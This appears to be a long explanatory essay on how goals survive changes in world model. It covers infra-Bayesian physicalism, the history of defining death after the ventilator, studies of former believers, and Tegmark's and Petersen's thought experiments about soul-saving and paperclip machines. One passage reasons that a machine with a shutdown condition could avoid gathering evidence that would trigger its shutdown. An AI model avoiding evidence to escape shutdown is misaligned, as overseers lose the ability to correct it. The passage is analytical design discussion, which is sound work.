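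Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, defines goals over the computations the universe carries out instead of over physical states, so it doesn't need the map. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example. If someone works out the product on a calculator, or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid, the history of the universe is consistent with only one answer, so the universe has carried out that computation. A function called the bridge transform takes the agent's beliefs about physics and about the results of computations, and returns its beliefs about which computations are carried out. Hypotheses with completely different physical states lead to beliefs about the same set of computations, so the goal stays defined when one hypothesis replaces another.

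The theory originally allowed only goals under which running more computations never makes the universe worse. This restriction, called the monotonicity principle, implies that nothing could be worse than the destruction of everything. The original bridge transform could establish that the universe runs a certain computation, but could never rule out that the universe runs all the others too. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by using a more conservative transform.

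To build a diamond maximizer this way, designers would choose a theory of physics in which they could define diamond. The agent would then try to make the universe run computations that simulate histories containing a lot of diamond. The choice of theory matters, because two definitions of diamond that agree in our universe could disagree in another. It is also unclear what happens if the chosen theory is only approximately true. For example, nothing in a five-cell corridor seems to depend on how a four-cell corridor would behave, so an agent with a goal about the four-cell computation might find that walking to the right-hand wall no longer counts toward its goal.

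## The definition of death after the mechanical ventilator

De Blanc's agent could use an algorithm to translate its goal, but people have to settle such questions by argument. Doctors, judges and legislators have argued about the meaning of death since the 1960s. Breathing, heartbeat and consciousness used to end within minutes of one another, so people rarely had to decide which one determined whether someone was alive. With the mechanical ventilator, which moves air in and out of the lungs, a patient could lose one and keep another.

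Many rules still depended on a single answer to whether a patient was alive or dead. Doctors must care for a living patient but can stop treating a corpse, heirs inherit only after a death, and surgeons may remove a heart only from a dead donor.

### How the signs of life came apart

The brainstem, at the base of the brain, controls breathing. If an injury destroys it, breathing stops and the heart soon fails for lack of oxygen. But the heart can beat without signals from the brain. A ventilator can therefore keep blood circulating in a patient whose whole brain has stopped working, as the President's Commission explained in *Defining Death* (1981), a report to the US government. The commission thought an adult's heart would usually stop within two to ten days even on a ventilator.

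Other injuries leave different signs of life intact. Four to six minutes without blood flow typically destroys the cortex, the brain's outer layer, while the tougher brainstem may survive. The patient can breathe unaided, yawn and follow a light with their eyes, but may never regain consciousness. Doctors call this a persistent vegetative state.

Earlier doubts about death were about how to detect it. In 1740 Jacques-Bénigne Winslow argued that only putrefaction proved a person was dead, and inventors designed coffins with speaking tubes for anyone buried alive. The stethoscope calmed these fears by letting doctors detect a faint heartbeat. A better instrument couldn't settle whether a ventilated patient was dead, because nobody doubted that the heart was beating.

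The Supreme Court of Arkansas faced an early version of the problem in 1958. A car crash had killed Hugh Smith immediately, and his wife Lucy died in hospital 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner asked the court to rule that they had died together, because both had lost the "power to will" at the same instant. The court refused to consider medical evidence for this claim and treated it as settled that someone who is breathing is alive.

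### From Harvard to the statute book

Ten years later, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School, whose thirteen members were mostly doctors, proposed a different answer. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) set out to make irreversible coma "a new criterion for death". The committee's reasons were that patients with no hope of recovery burdened their families and hospitals short of beds, and that the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

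The committee required that the patient not respond even to intense pain, show no reflexes, and neither move nor breathe unaided. Doctors would check for breathing by switching off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the findings. Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, both of which can make a living brain appear dead.

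These tests can show that a brain will never work again, but the committee said little about whether the patient is then dead. It observed that a stopped heart used to be an accurate enough criterion because the brain died a few minutes later. This suggests that the brain had mattered all along, but someone who cared about the heart could reply that the heart also used to stop when the brain died.

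The committee also advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, it warned, they would be turning it off while the law still considered the patient alive. The committee expected courts to follow medical opinion without new legislation, but Kansas passed a statute in 1970 and about half the states had one by the end of the decade.

To make these laws uniform, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* (1980), which the President's Commission endorsed in 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead once they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The drafters explicitly excluded the vegetative state and left the choice of tests to doctors. According to the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, 40 of 56 US jurisdictions have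 adopted the Act and the others have substantially similar rules.

The President's Commission insisted that there is only one kind of death, even if the law has two criteria for it. In its view, life consists in the body's working as an integrated whole, and breathing and heartbeat had only ever been signs of this. Brain tests gave doctors a "new window on the same phenomenon". BCCLA's *The Canadian Law Reform Commission's Definition of Death* quotes a simpler proposal from Canada's Law Reform Commission, in which death is the loss of all brain functions and a prolonged absence of breathing and circulation is evidence of that loss.

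### The British standard

British doctors have accepted a different definition since 1979. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, in *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. Losing the brainstem removes both capacities. *The UK Definition of Death*, from the Scottish Intensive Care Society, explains that the brainstem controls breathing and that the network of nerves that keeps a person conscious runs through it.

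The academy accepts that other parts of the brain may still be active when doctors confirm a death, provided that this activity doesn't indicate any form of consciousness. The UK has no statutory definition, but the House of Lords recognised brainstem death as legal death in 1993, and the Court of Appeal did so again in 2020 and 2023.

The American and British standards usually agree about a patient. A third proposal, the higher-brain definition, would count people as dead once they had permanently lost consciousness, even if they could breathe. A fourth would keep the traditional test of circulation. Taken literally, the four give these verdicts:

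| Patient | Whole brain | Brainstem | Higher brain | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and brain have both stopped for good | Dead | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| No brain function, heart beating on a ventilator | Dead | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Brainstem lost, but another part of the brain still regulates the kidneys | Alive | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Breathing unaided, consciousness gone for good | Alive | Alive | Dead | Alive |

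Before ventilators, nearly every death fitted the first row. All four definitions are therefore faithful to the old concept of death, just as rest mass and relativistic mass are both faithful to Newton's concept of mass.

### Reasons for each definition

The case for the whole-brain definition rested on the claim that the brain integrates the body's functions. Critics told the President's Commission that a body in intensive care could keep a steady temperature, process food and dispose of waste without a brain, so the machines must be replacing the brainstem. The commission replied that no machine could replace the brainstem's many functions, and that what remained was a set of separately maintained parts. It compared such a patient to a decapitated body that doctors had kept from bleeding.

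Later cases weakened this reply. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on the history of the Act, reports that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. The neurologist Alan Shewmon supported the higher-brain definition early in his career, then the whole-brain one, and finally rejected every definition based only on the brain.

The British definition doesn't depend on integration, so these long survivals don't refute it. Its weakness is that it combines the capacity for consciousness with the capacity to breathe without making clear why both matter. If death matters so much because consciousness is lost, a patient who breathes but will never regain consciousness has already suffered that loss. A defender could answer that being alive has a mental side and a bodily side, and that a person is dead only when both are gone.

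Supporters of the higher-brain definition accept that it would count some people who can breathe unaided as dead. The philosopher Daniel Wikler told the President's Commission that personal identity depends on continuing mental processes, so the person ceases to exist when these end. The commission thought that calling such patients dead would radically change the meaning of the word. The definition would also be hard to apply, because consciousness probably depends on the cortex and the brainstem working together, and doctors can't test for it by examining one region.

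The circulatory definition stays closest to what families see, which is a warm body with a pulse. It also has religious support, though religious authorities disagree. Two rabbis testified to the commission about Jewish law. J. David Bleich held that a person is not dead while blood is still flowing, even if a machine is driving it. Moses Tendler argued that the complete loss of brain function is death because it is "physiological decapitation."

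### Families and the paused revision

In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family rejected the diagnosis and moved her to New Jersey, whose own statute includes both criteria but bars doctors from using the brain criterion if this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Jahi was therefore legally dead in one state and alive in another until her heart stopped in 2018. Her family and some doctors believed she had begun to respond to commands. If they were right, the dispute was partly about the diagnosis, but it could have arisen even if everyone had agreed on the condition of her brain.

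The Act's wording created a second problem. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, the part of the brain that helps control how concentrated their urine is. These patients have not lost "all functions of the entire brain", so the accepted tests don't establish what the law requires.

The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Act under an earlier name, tried to revise it. Its draft *Determination of Death Act* (2023) offered two options. One kept the old wording. The other replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" and required only permanent coma, the end of spontaneous breathing and the loss of brainstem reflexes. This change would have brought the law close to the British standard and to what American doctors test.

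The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that the second option replaced whole-brain death with "partial brain death". Most medical organisations took the other side and wanted the law to match medical standards, according to NYU Langone's account of the neurologist Ariane Lewis's review of 41 medical, advocacy and transplant groups. The commission couldn't settle the matter. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who had been leading the work, described it as paused in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024), which left the 1980 wording in place.

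Families have since begun to contest the diagnosis before doctors can make it. After a two-year-old girl's drowning accident in Texas on Memorial Day 2026, her parents sued to stop the hospital from testing her for brain death (Ma, 2026, *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain death testing*). A patient whose heart is beating doesn't meet the first criterion for death, and doctors can't apply the second without the tests.

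### Restarting the blood

Transplant surgeons have recently separated the Act's two criteria in the opposite direction. Donors who die when their hearts stop made up 12% of deceased donors in the US in 2010 and 43% in 2024, according to OPTN (2026), the network that runs the country's transplant system. In a procedure called normothermic regional perfusion, doctors declare such a donor dead and, minutes later, use a pump to restore blood flow to the organs and preserve them. They clamp the vessels to the head so that no blood reaches the brain.

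Critics say the pump undoes the condition that made the donor dead. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that surgeons are taking organs "from people who are no longer dead". Organ procurement organisations answer in AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026) that the procedure starts only after a medical team independent of the donation process has determined that the donor is dead.

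Changing "irreversible" to "permanent" wouldn't resolve this. The pump shows that the circulation could be restarted, so its loss wasn't irreversible. Nor is the loss permanent, if that means nobody will restart the circulation, because the surgeons are about to do so. The best defence is that the donor is dead because the brain will never again receive blood, but this justifies a declaration based on circulation by appealing to the brain. The President's Commission estimated that a brain stops working completely only after at least 10 to 15 minutes without blood. If the pump starts sooner, the clamp may help cause the brain's death, not just prevent its recovery.

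The clamps don't always keep blood from reaching the brain. OPTN confirmed extremely rare cases of this in *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), and the transplant surgeon Claire Morgan told NPR that she had seen signs of life. On November 6, 2026, OPTN's board approved the first national rules for the procedure, which take effect on December 6. Surgeons must now also cut the vessels above the clamp so that any blood getting past it drains away. Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, since most surgeons already did it.

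### Discovery or decision?

The President's Commission presented the new criterion as a discovery about what the old tests had always measured. If the change had been only a discovery, evidence that a body can stay integrated without a brain should have led the criterion's supporters to count some brain-dead patients as alive. Shewmon did change his mind, but the law stayed the same, and neither option in the 2023 draft would have restored the old circulatory standard. Many people continued to count brain-dead patients as dead after they stopped believing the argument for doing so, much as some people keep a moral rule after losing the faith that justified it.

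The new definition of death was certainly in part a decision. The commission itself called the brain's priority over other organs "admittedly arbitrary in the sense of representing a choice", although it said there were good reasons for the choice and that most experts and laypeople shared it. People had always cared about consciousness, breathing and a body that worked as a whole. After the ventilator was introduced, they learned that a patient could lose some of these and keep others, and then decided which combination to call death.

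Transplantation helps explain why they had to decide. The burden on families and hospitals didn't require a new definition, since doctors could have stopped treating hopeless patients while still regarding them as alive. Pope Pius XII had accepted in 1957 that doctors needn't continue extraordinary treatment indefinitely. But removing a beating heart would kill a living donor. The President's Council on Bioethics noted in *Controversies in the Determination of Death* that most transplanted organs from deceased donors in the US came from people whom doctors had declared dead by the brain standard. India's government has been open about the connection. Its uniform rules for certifying brainstem death aim partly to increase donation, as Bajeli-Datt (2026) reports in *Centre asks states to ensure hospitals follow national guidelines*.

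The American drafters rejected a higher-brain definition even though it would have made more organ donors available, so the need for organs didn't determine their choice. They also kept the Act separate from the law on organ gifts so that one definition would apply for every purpose, including inheritance and criminal trials.

### How far people agree

The old concept still worked for most deaths. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges estimates that doctors in the UK use the neurological criteria for about 1,500 patients a year, out of well over half a million deaths. The drafters of the American Act likewise expected doctors to determine death by heart and lung function in the overwhelming majority of cases.

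Views on the harder cases have also converged somewhat. De Georgia, in *History of brain death as death*, finds that countries around the world widely accept brain death as death, though many of the controversies remain. This is weaker evidence of a common target than it appears, because the countries didn't reach their answers independently. The British academy borrowed wording from American, Canadian, Australian and international guidance to encourage a common approach. British doctors also went back to an earlier term, writing "permanent" in 1976, "irreversible" in 1998 and 2008, and "permanent" again in 2025, so their wording hasn't moved steadily in one direction.

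Two doctors can also agree on a diagnosis but mean different things by it. An American and a British doctor may declare the same patient dead, the American because the whole brain has stopped and the British doctor because the patient can never wake or breathe. They would notice the difference only with a patient like the one in the third row of the table. More medical knowledge would help them identify such patients, but it might not settle which definition is right, since Bleich and Tendler disagreed even though they agreed on what a ventilator does.

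## The soul-saving machine and people who lose their faith

After the ventilator made it possible for some signs of life to continue without others, people could still choose which signs to count as life. A discovery can also show that the thing a goal is about doesn't exist, which leaves nothing to choose from. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) imagines engineers who tell a machine to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first, the machine encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and consciousness, and learns that there are no souls.

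Tegmark thinks any goal stated in terms of people's present understanding might turn out to be undefined, including "maximise the meaningfulness of human life". Words such as "good" and "meaningful" come from brains that evolved to survive and reproduce, so a superintelligence might find no rigorous definition for them. He says a well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may never end, and most possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has preferences about them. He considers only goals about physical quantities safe from this problem.

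This sets the standard for a well-defined goal too high. An agent can choose between two plans by ranking their likely outcomes, without ranking every possible arrangement of particles. Souls are also an unusual example. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay *Ontological crisis in humans* distinguishes things that turn out not to be fundamental from things that turn out not to be real, and thinks the second kind is much harder to handle. Heat, diamonds and people are all of the first kind, unlike souls. Tegmark's example shows that a goal can lose its object, but gives little idea of how often this would happen.

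### What the machine would do next

The machine's behavior after its discovery depends on how its designers built it. Suppose it still assigns a small probability to the existence of souls, and the same utility to every outcome in a world without them. Like the diamond maximizer that could believe only in classical atoms, it will then act for the improbable worlds in which its goal makes sense, and will keep promoting church attendance as before.

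Its choices would then depend on theories it considers almost certainly false. Suppose it initially gives a probability of 0.6 to the theory that churchgoing saves souls and 0.4 to the theory that charity does. It can run one campaign, for either churchgoing or charity, which will save a million souls if the corresponding theory is true. It chooses churchgoing, which saves 600,000 souls in expectation, over charity, which saves 400,000. If neuroscience makes both theories a billion times less likely, it still chooses churchgoing, by 0.0006 expected souls to 0.0004. But if the evidence makes the churchgoing theory two billion times less likely, and the charity theory only one billion, the expected total for churchgoing falls to 0.0003 and the machine switches to charity.

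The machine becomes indifferent only if p is exactly zero. Evidence that is very unlikely in a world with souls can't reduce p that far, so the designers would have to make p zero themselves, perhaps by rounding down tiny probabilities. Every action would then have the same utility, and the machine would choose by whatever rule it uses to break ties. It might do nothing, act at random or take the first action on a list. It would have no reason to resist being given a new goal or to avoid doing harm.

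Some utility functions wouldn't return a number at all. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and has a goal defined in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces its world model with one based on particle physics. The utility function, which was written to take coins and furniture as input, now receives a list of particles. It returns an error, and the robot crashes.

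Designers who wanted the soul machine to find a substitute would have to give it a rule for choosing one. The rule might translate "soul" as a person's memories and character, but it would also need a counterpart for "heaven". Depending on the rule, the machine might copy people's minds into a pleasant simulation or try to make living people content. De Blanc's algorithm would always produce some translation, even if souls have no counterpart, because it has to match every new state to old ones. A designer could limit how much distortion to accept, but would have to choose the limit.

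A machine with a second goal could fall back on it. Suppose the machine can use its resources either to save one soul, if souls exist, or to feed one hungry person. It gives 1,000 points to a saved soul and 1 point to a person fed. When p is 0.5, trying to save a soul is worth 500 points, so the machine tries to save a soul. Once p falls below one in a thousand, it feeds people instead. But if its designers gave souls absolute priority over food, it would keep trying to save souls at any probability above zero. Another commenter on Dai's essay applies the same reasoning to someone who puts God's displeasure above every other evil. In practice, such a person can ignore the other evils almost entirely, but they suddenly matter once the person stops believing in God.

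Designers could also specify what the machine should do if its goal refers to something that doesn't exist. In a footnote to *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers an AI told to discover and follow objective morality. He is inclined to think there is no such thing, and suggests instructing the AI to shut itself down, or take some other harmless action, if it finds this out.

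Depending on its details, such an instruction can give the machine a reason not to run an experiment. Suppose the soul machine currently puts p at 1% and will shut down if p ever falls below 0.1%. An experiment on consciousness would probably push p below that limit. If the machine would otherwise try to save souls in the same way whatever the result, the experiment can't improve its plans, but a misleading result could stop it from saving souls that do exist.

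The designers could avoid this by including the shutdown in the utility function, for example by making shutdown worth as much as one saved soul. The machine would then no longer have a reason to avoid evidence. If its best plan would save a billion souls, it would shut down once p was below one in a billion. But a more capable machine with a plan to save a trillion souls would keep going until p was below one in a trillion.

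| Design choice | What the machine does after the discovery |
|---|---|
| Souls keep a tiny probability, and all soulless worlds have equal utility | Goes on trying to save souls |
| Tiny probabilities count as zero | Becomes indifferent and follows its tie-breaking rule |
| The utility function accepts only states of the old model | Crashes |
| A translation rule must always return an answer | Pursues a substitute |
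| A second goal has its own weight | Changes to the second goal |
| Shutdown has a small utility of its own | Shuts down once souls are improbable enough |

### Whether the example refutes goal preservation

Tegmark presented the soul machine as a problem for the view that advanced agents keep their goals. Yudkowsky replied that it was a reasonable example of an ontological crisis, but that the machine's utility function could stay the same throughout. A machine that acts for the sake of improbable worlds where souls exist has kept its goal, even though it is now useless to its designers. Yudkowsky is right about that machine, but one that adopts a substitute does replace its original goal.

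Tegmark also argues that a machine might come to understand where its goal came from and reject that goal. He compares this to contraception, which people use to subvert the "goal" their genes gave them. In a later version of the argument, *Friendly AI* (2017), he asks readers to imagine being a robot that ants built to improve their anthills. With human-level understanding, the robot might lose interest in anthills and find a way to override its urge to protect ants.

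Yudkowsky's reply to the comparison with genes is convincing. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex, but not a desire to have as many descendants as possible, so someone who uses contraception isn't giving up a goal they once had. The reply doesn't resolve the case of the soul-saving machine, though, because saving souls is the machine's own goal, and it discovers that there are no souls to save.

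They also disagreed about whether the human example shows that such crises can be solved. Yudkowsky pointed out that people still understood what it means for someone to be happy after learning that brains are made of neurons. Dai doubted that people have a general method for making such adjustments that engineers could copy. Tegmark agreed that de Blanc's corridor example arguably has a best answer, but thought there might be no real solution if an agent's whole worldview collapsed.

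Häggström takes Tegmark's argument seriously but doesn't accept it as a refutation. In 2014 he called both the orthogonality thesis and goal-content integrity plausible but unproven. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) treats Tegmark's argument as one of four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals. The others concern self-referential contradictions, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. Häggström concludes that the criticisms justify caution about predictions based on the theory but are "far from conclusive". He hasn't abandoned the theory since, and in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) he defends the standard argument for AI risk against a claim that it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

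The soul example seems to show that a machine can keep its utility function and still do nothing its designers would recognise as worthwhile. It doesn't seem to threaten weak orthogonality, because a very intelligent machine could go on trying to save souls.

### What former believers keep

Many people have gone through something like the soul machine's discovery. The reference entry on ontological crises at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Believers' goals may suddenly become obsolete or even nonsensical, and they have to reconstruct their preferences to fit their new view of the world. If people usually keep their values through this change, that might be a reason to expect machines to do the same.

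In *Religious residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues looked for lasting effects of religion in three studies comparing people who were currently religious, formerly religious and never religious. According to Young's *People who have lost their religion show "residues" of religious past* (2020), the first study asked 3,071 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong about their religious history, their attitudes to God and how helpful they were to others. About 21% were formerly religious. On several measures, including helpfulness and wanting everyone in a group to do well, currently religious people scored highest, followed by formerly religious people and then those who had never been religious.

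The second study measured what people did as well as what they said about themselves. It recruited 1,626 people from the same countries, with equal numbers in each group, and let them donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Current believers gave the most and people who had never been religious gave the least, with former believers in between. Participants could also volunteer between 5 and 15 minutes for another survey. Among those who volunteered, current believers gave more time than either other group.

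The third study used data on 31,604 people in New Zealand, from annual surveys between 2009 and 2017. Religious people were about twice as likely as non-religious people to volunteer. In any given year, volunteers who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop.

Young objects that participants in the first two studies had to state their religious identity at the start, which may have prompted current and former believers to think about religious ideals and act more generously. Van Tongeren considers this unlikely because the participants answered many different questions. Young also notes that many non-religious people volunteer, and that someone who thinks of themselves as a volunteer may keep volunteering whether or not they are religious. The New Zealand result could therefore reflect a habit that never depended on religion.

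Related work found the same order in people's moral views. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) measured support for five "moral foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, current believers showed the most support, former believers showed less, and people who had never been religious showed the least. A third study, which surveyed 2,071 adolescents and young adults four times, also found this residue of religion in former believers but suggested that it may fade.

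*Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done with religion*, an article in The Conversation by some of the researchers, reports that former believers supported fairness about as much as current believers did. It also describes another project that followed young people for 10 to 11 years, into their mid-to-late twenties. Those who left religion placed less value on security, conformity and tradition than those who stayed, but more than those who had never been religious. For benevolence, the difference between former believers and the never religious wasn't statistically significant. The religious residue was strongest among former evangelical Protestants. The longer people had been away from religion, the more their values resembled those of people who had never been religious.

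Not every study finds a residue. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) surveyed 1,304 American adults and found no significant differences between the three groups in their support for cooperative values, such as loyalty to family and deference to authority. People's politics also seem to change when they leave religion. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) used eight samples totaling 11,017 participants from three countries and found that former believers held significantly more liberal attitudes than current believers.

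These results suggest that many values partly survive the loss of religion, then drift towards those of people who were never religious. But most of the studies classify people by religious identity, which isn't the same as their world model. *How can big data shape the field of non-religion studies?* cites research in which 25% of people who scored high on a scale of supernatural belief had no religious affiliation. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examines negative religious beliefs that linger after people leave religion. Someone who stops going to church but still fears hell hasn't made the same discovery as the soul-saving machine.

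### Whether people have faced the same crisis

Dai doubts that losing faith is much of an ontological crisis. An atheist's world contains everything in a believer's world (the self, other people and "dumb matter") except the gods. That difference is small compared with the change from either world to a world of particles. A former believer can still recognise a hungry neighbour without translating "neighbour" into new terms.

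Dai thinks people haven't completed the larger change either. People ordinarily treat pain as a label attached to a person, and someone can be selfish just by treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. An agent whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. People who learn physics keep their old model, don't rewrite their values in terms of particles, and use the new formulas when they need better predictions.

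Dai calls this rather clever, because it lets people benefit from physics without deciding which patterns of particles are pain. But he doesn't expect it to work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. "Self" and "other people" would no longer be clear categories, and there might be no principled way to translate values that depend on them. He thinks the problem might have no solution and nihilism might be a legitimate response.

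Another commenter on the essay raises the opposite problem, that too many translations give the right answers in familiar situations. The mass machine had this problem too. It is more likely with goals about people, since people still exist in a world of particles. Dai's worry that no translation will be acceptable fits souls better.

### Rescuing values after losing God

Arbital is more optimistic about how people should respond. By default, it recommends continuing to value something after learning what it consists of, as with heat. This rule doesn't apply to God, because the discovery is that God doesn't exist. Suppose someone believes that good actions are good because God wants them, then loses their faith. They could despair, look for the nearest thing to God and obey that, or return to their earlier feelings, like the person who stopped believing in caloric. Arbital favors the last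 option, because the religious theory depended on a factual mistake, while feelings such as sympathy may not.

Some agents have no earlier feelings to return to when they lose their faith. Arbital imagines aliens born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. When they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything, they might decide to obey queens who know a lot, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. The soul machine is in a similar position if saving souls is its only goal, but it has no close substitute for souls, whereas the aliens can at least turn to a queen who knows a lot.

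It is also unclear how far back people should go in revising their moral views. The belief that God created souls equal seems to have contributed to opposition to slavery, so someone who discarded every moral view with a mistaken belief in its history might discard the idea of equal rights. Arbital leaves open whether to keep such views wherever possible, keep only those with sound reasoning behind them, or start again from feelings alone.

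Free will raises the same problem. Many people think we are responsible only for actions we choose freely, in a sense that seems incompatible with those actions having physical causes. A commenter on Dai's essay says that some people respond by denying that humans are purely physical, while others revise their idea of free will. Arbital recommends revision, and suggests asking what people would think about responsibility if they had grown up taking the laws of physics for granted. This advice is useful to someone who wants to keep holding people responsible, but it doesn't show that everyone who learns the same physics will end up with the same idea of responsibility.

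### What human resilience implies for machines

People may cope with changes in their beliefs because they never had a single fixed goal. Arbital accepts that people don't have utility functions, since experiments can expose inconsistencies in their preferences. A person whose values are loose and partly contradictory can adjust them without noticing a break. A machine that maximises one explicit quantity has much less room to adjust.

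People also have several independent reasons for most of what they value. Suppose a believer gives $10 a month to charity: $6 out of sympathy, $2 out of a habit acquired at church and $2 out of a wish to obey God. Someone who has never been religious gives $6 out of sympathy alone. When the believer loses faith, the donation falls to $8, and if the habit then fades, it falls to $6. These invented numbers reproduce both the order of the three groups and the gradual fading that researchers observed. In this example, the believer gave up the goal of obeying God without translating it into another goal, and the other motives continued.

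Designers could protect a machine in the same way by giving it several goals, as with the machine that turned from saving souls to feeding people. The machine would remain useful after one goal dissolved, but that goal would still be lost. This would help only if the goals didn't all depend on the same mistaken belief.

The choice of examples may make people look more resilient than they are. Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that discussions usually choose cases where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. Heat is one such case, but it is less obvious how people would want to adapt their values about the self to a world of copied minds.

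People also tend to judge a change in their values by the values they ended up with. One reader of Dai's essay describes being depressed for two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning. The reader then decided that caring about things was just how their brain worked, and now considers this outlook better than the old one. The new outlook may be better, but the reader already holds it when making that judgement. Arbital mentions a similar worry about the ancient Greeks, who might have been horrified by how little later generations would value a glorious death in battle. Few people today see the loss of that value as a failure of human goals to survive.

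The same bias could affect research on former believers. Secular people value charity and fairness, so a study that finds former believers still hold these values seems to show that the important things survived. A missionary might have said that saving souls was the important thing, and would count a generous atheist as a complete failure. In *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion*, only 20% of former believers remembered having been deeply committed to their religion. Perhaps the rest never were, but people who no longer value religion might also underestimate how much it once meant to them.

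Researchers can rely less on people's memories by asking about their values both before and after they leave religion, as the 10-year project did. But the researchers still choose which values to ask about, so a test of whether the believers' own goals had survived would have to let the believers say in advance what they would count as a loss.

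## The paperclip maximizer: arguments that better understanding makes goals converge

Unlike the soul-saving machine, which discovered that souls don't exist, a paperclip maximizer has a goal that refers to something real. But it may run into trouble by succeeding. Suppose it has turned all the paper on Earth, and everyone who might have used a paperclip, into bent steel wire. It then has to decide whether the pieces of wire are still paperclips, since there is nothing left for them to clip.

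Several writers think that intelligent agents' goals tend towards a common target, but they disagree about what the target is.

| Argument | Why goals would change | Where they would end up | Prospects for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | An agent has to work out what its goal means | Human morality, or somewhere unpredictable | Good, or unknown |
| Definability | Goals in everyday terms stop making sense | A simple physical quantity | Poor |
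| Selection | Agents with costly goals lose to other agents | Intelligence or power | Uncertain |

The same agent couldn't reach all of these outcomes, because a machine that had come to share human morality wouldn't turn the Earth into computers.

### What counts as a paperclip

The word "paperclip" leaves many cases open. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether a machine should count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips so flimsy they would snap in use, or clips in a simulated world. Showing the machine a sample wouldn't settle these cases, because the machine would still need to know whether to copy the sample's shape, its history or the dust on its surface.

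Petersen points out that the machine would be much less dangerous if a clip counted only when it had some chance of being useful. But this reading isn't safe by itself. If a clip counted only while it held ten sheets of paper, the machine would turn roughly 2% of the available matter into clips and the rest into paper, since a clip weighs about 1 gram and ten sheets weigh about 50. If each clip also needed a user, the machine would have a reason to keep people alive, but only so that they could use clips.

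### From paperclips to ethics

Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that a machine with a goal of any complexity must learn what its goal is. An argument he draws from the philosopher David Hume seems to make this impossible. If the machine revises its final goal to meet some standard, that standard was its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which guides the machine without being a goal itself. A goal that both requires and rules out clips under 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to find a tiebreaker. A goal of making clips from a material that doesn't exist conflicts with the machine's beliefs, so the machine has to revise that goal too.

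Petersen sees this kind of reasoning in a design that Bostrom discusses, in which a machine gives each possible utility function a probability and acts on the weighted average. An invented example shows how averaging could go wrong. Suppose the machine is 70% sure that only useful paperclips count and 30% sure that anything shaped like a paperclip counts. Leaving people alone would produce a thousand useful clips, which count either way, for a value of 1,000. Turning everyone into wire would produce a million useless clips, for an expected value of 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 300,000. The machine would therefore turn everyone into wire, unless it was at least 99.9% sure that useless clips don't count.

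Coherence within one agent doesn't guarantee ethical behaviour either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. In the rest of the argument, Petersen therefore tries to extend coherence from one agent to everyone.

Petersen's argument begins with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In a version by the philosopher Sharon Street, a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd goal. He concludes that a coherent agent must share its goals with its future selves.

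For software, there may be no clear difference between a future self and someone else, because a program can copy itself or exchange memories with another program. Bostrom suggested that it might be better to distinguish such agents by "teleological threads", the goals that run through them, than by their bodies. Petersen adds that these threads also run back to the machine's designers, who directed it towards their goals just as it directs its successors towards its own. The machine should therefore interpret its goal as they would and make useful paperclips. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, the machine would see no sharp distinction between her goals and other people's. It would look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

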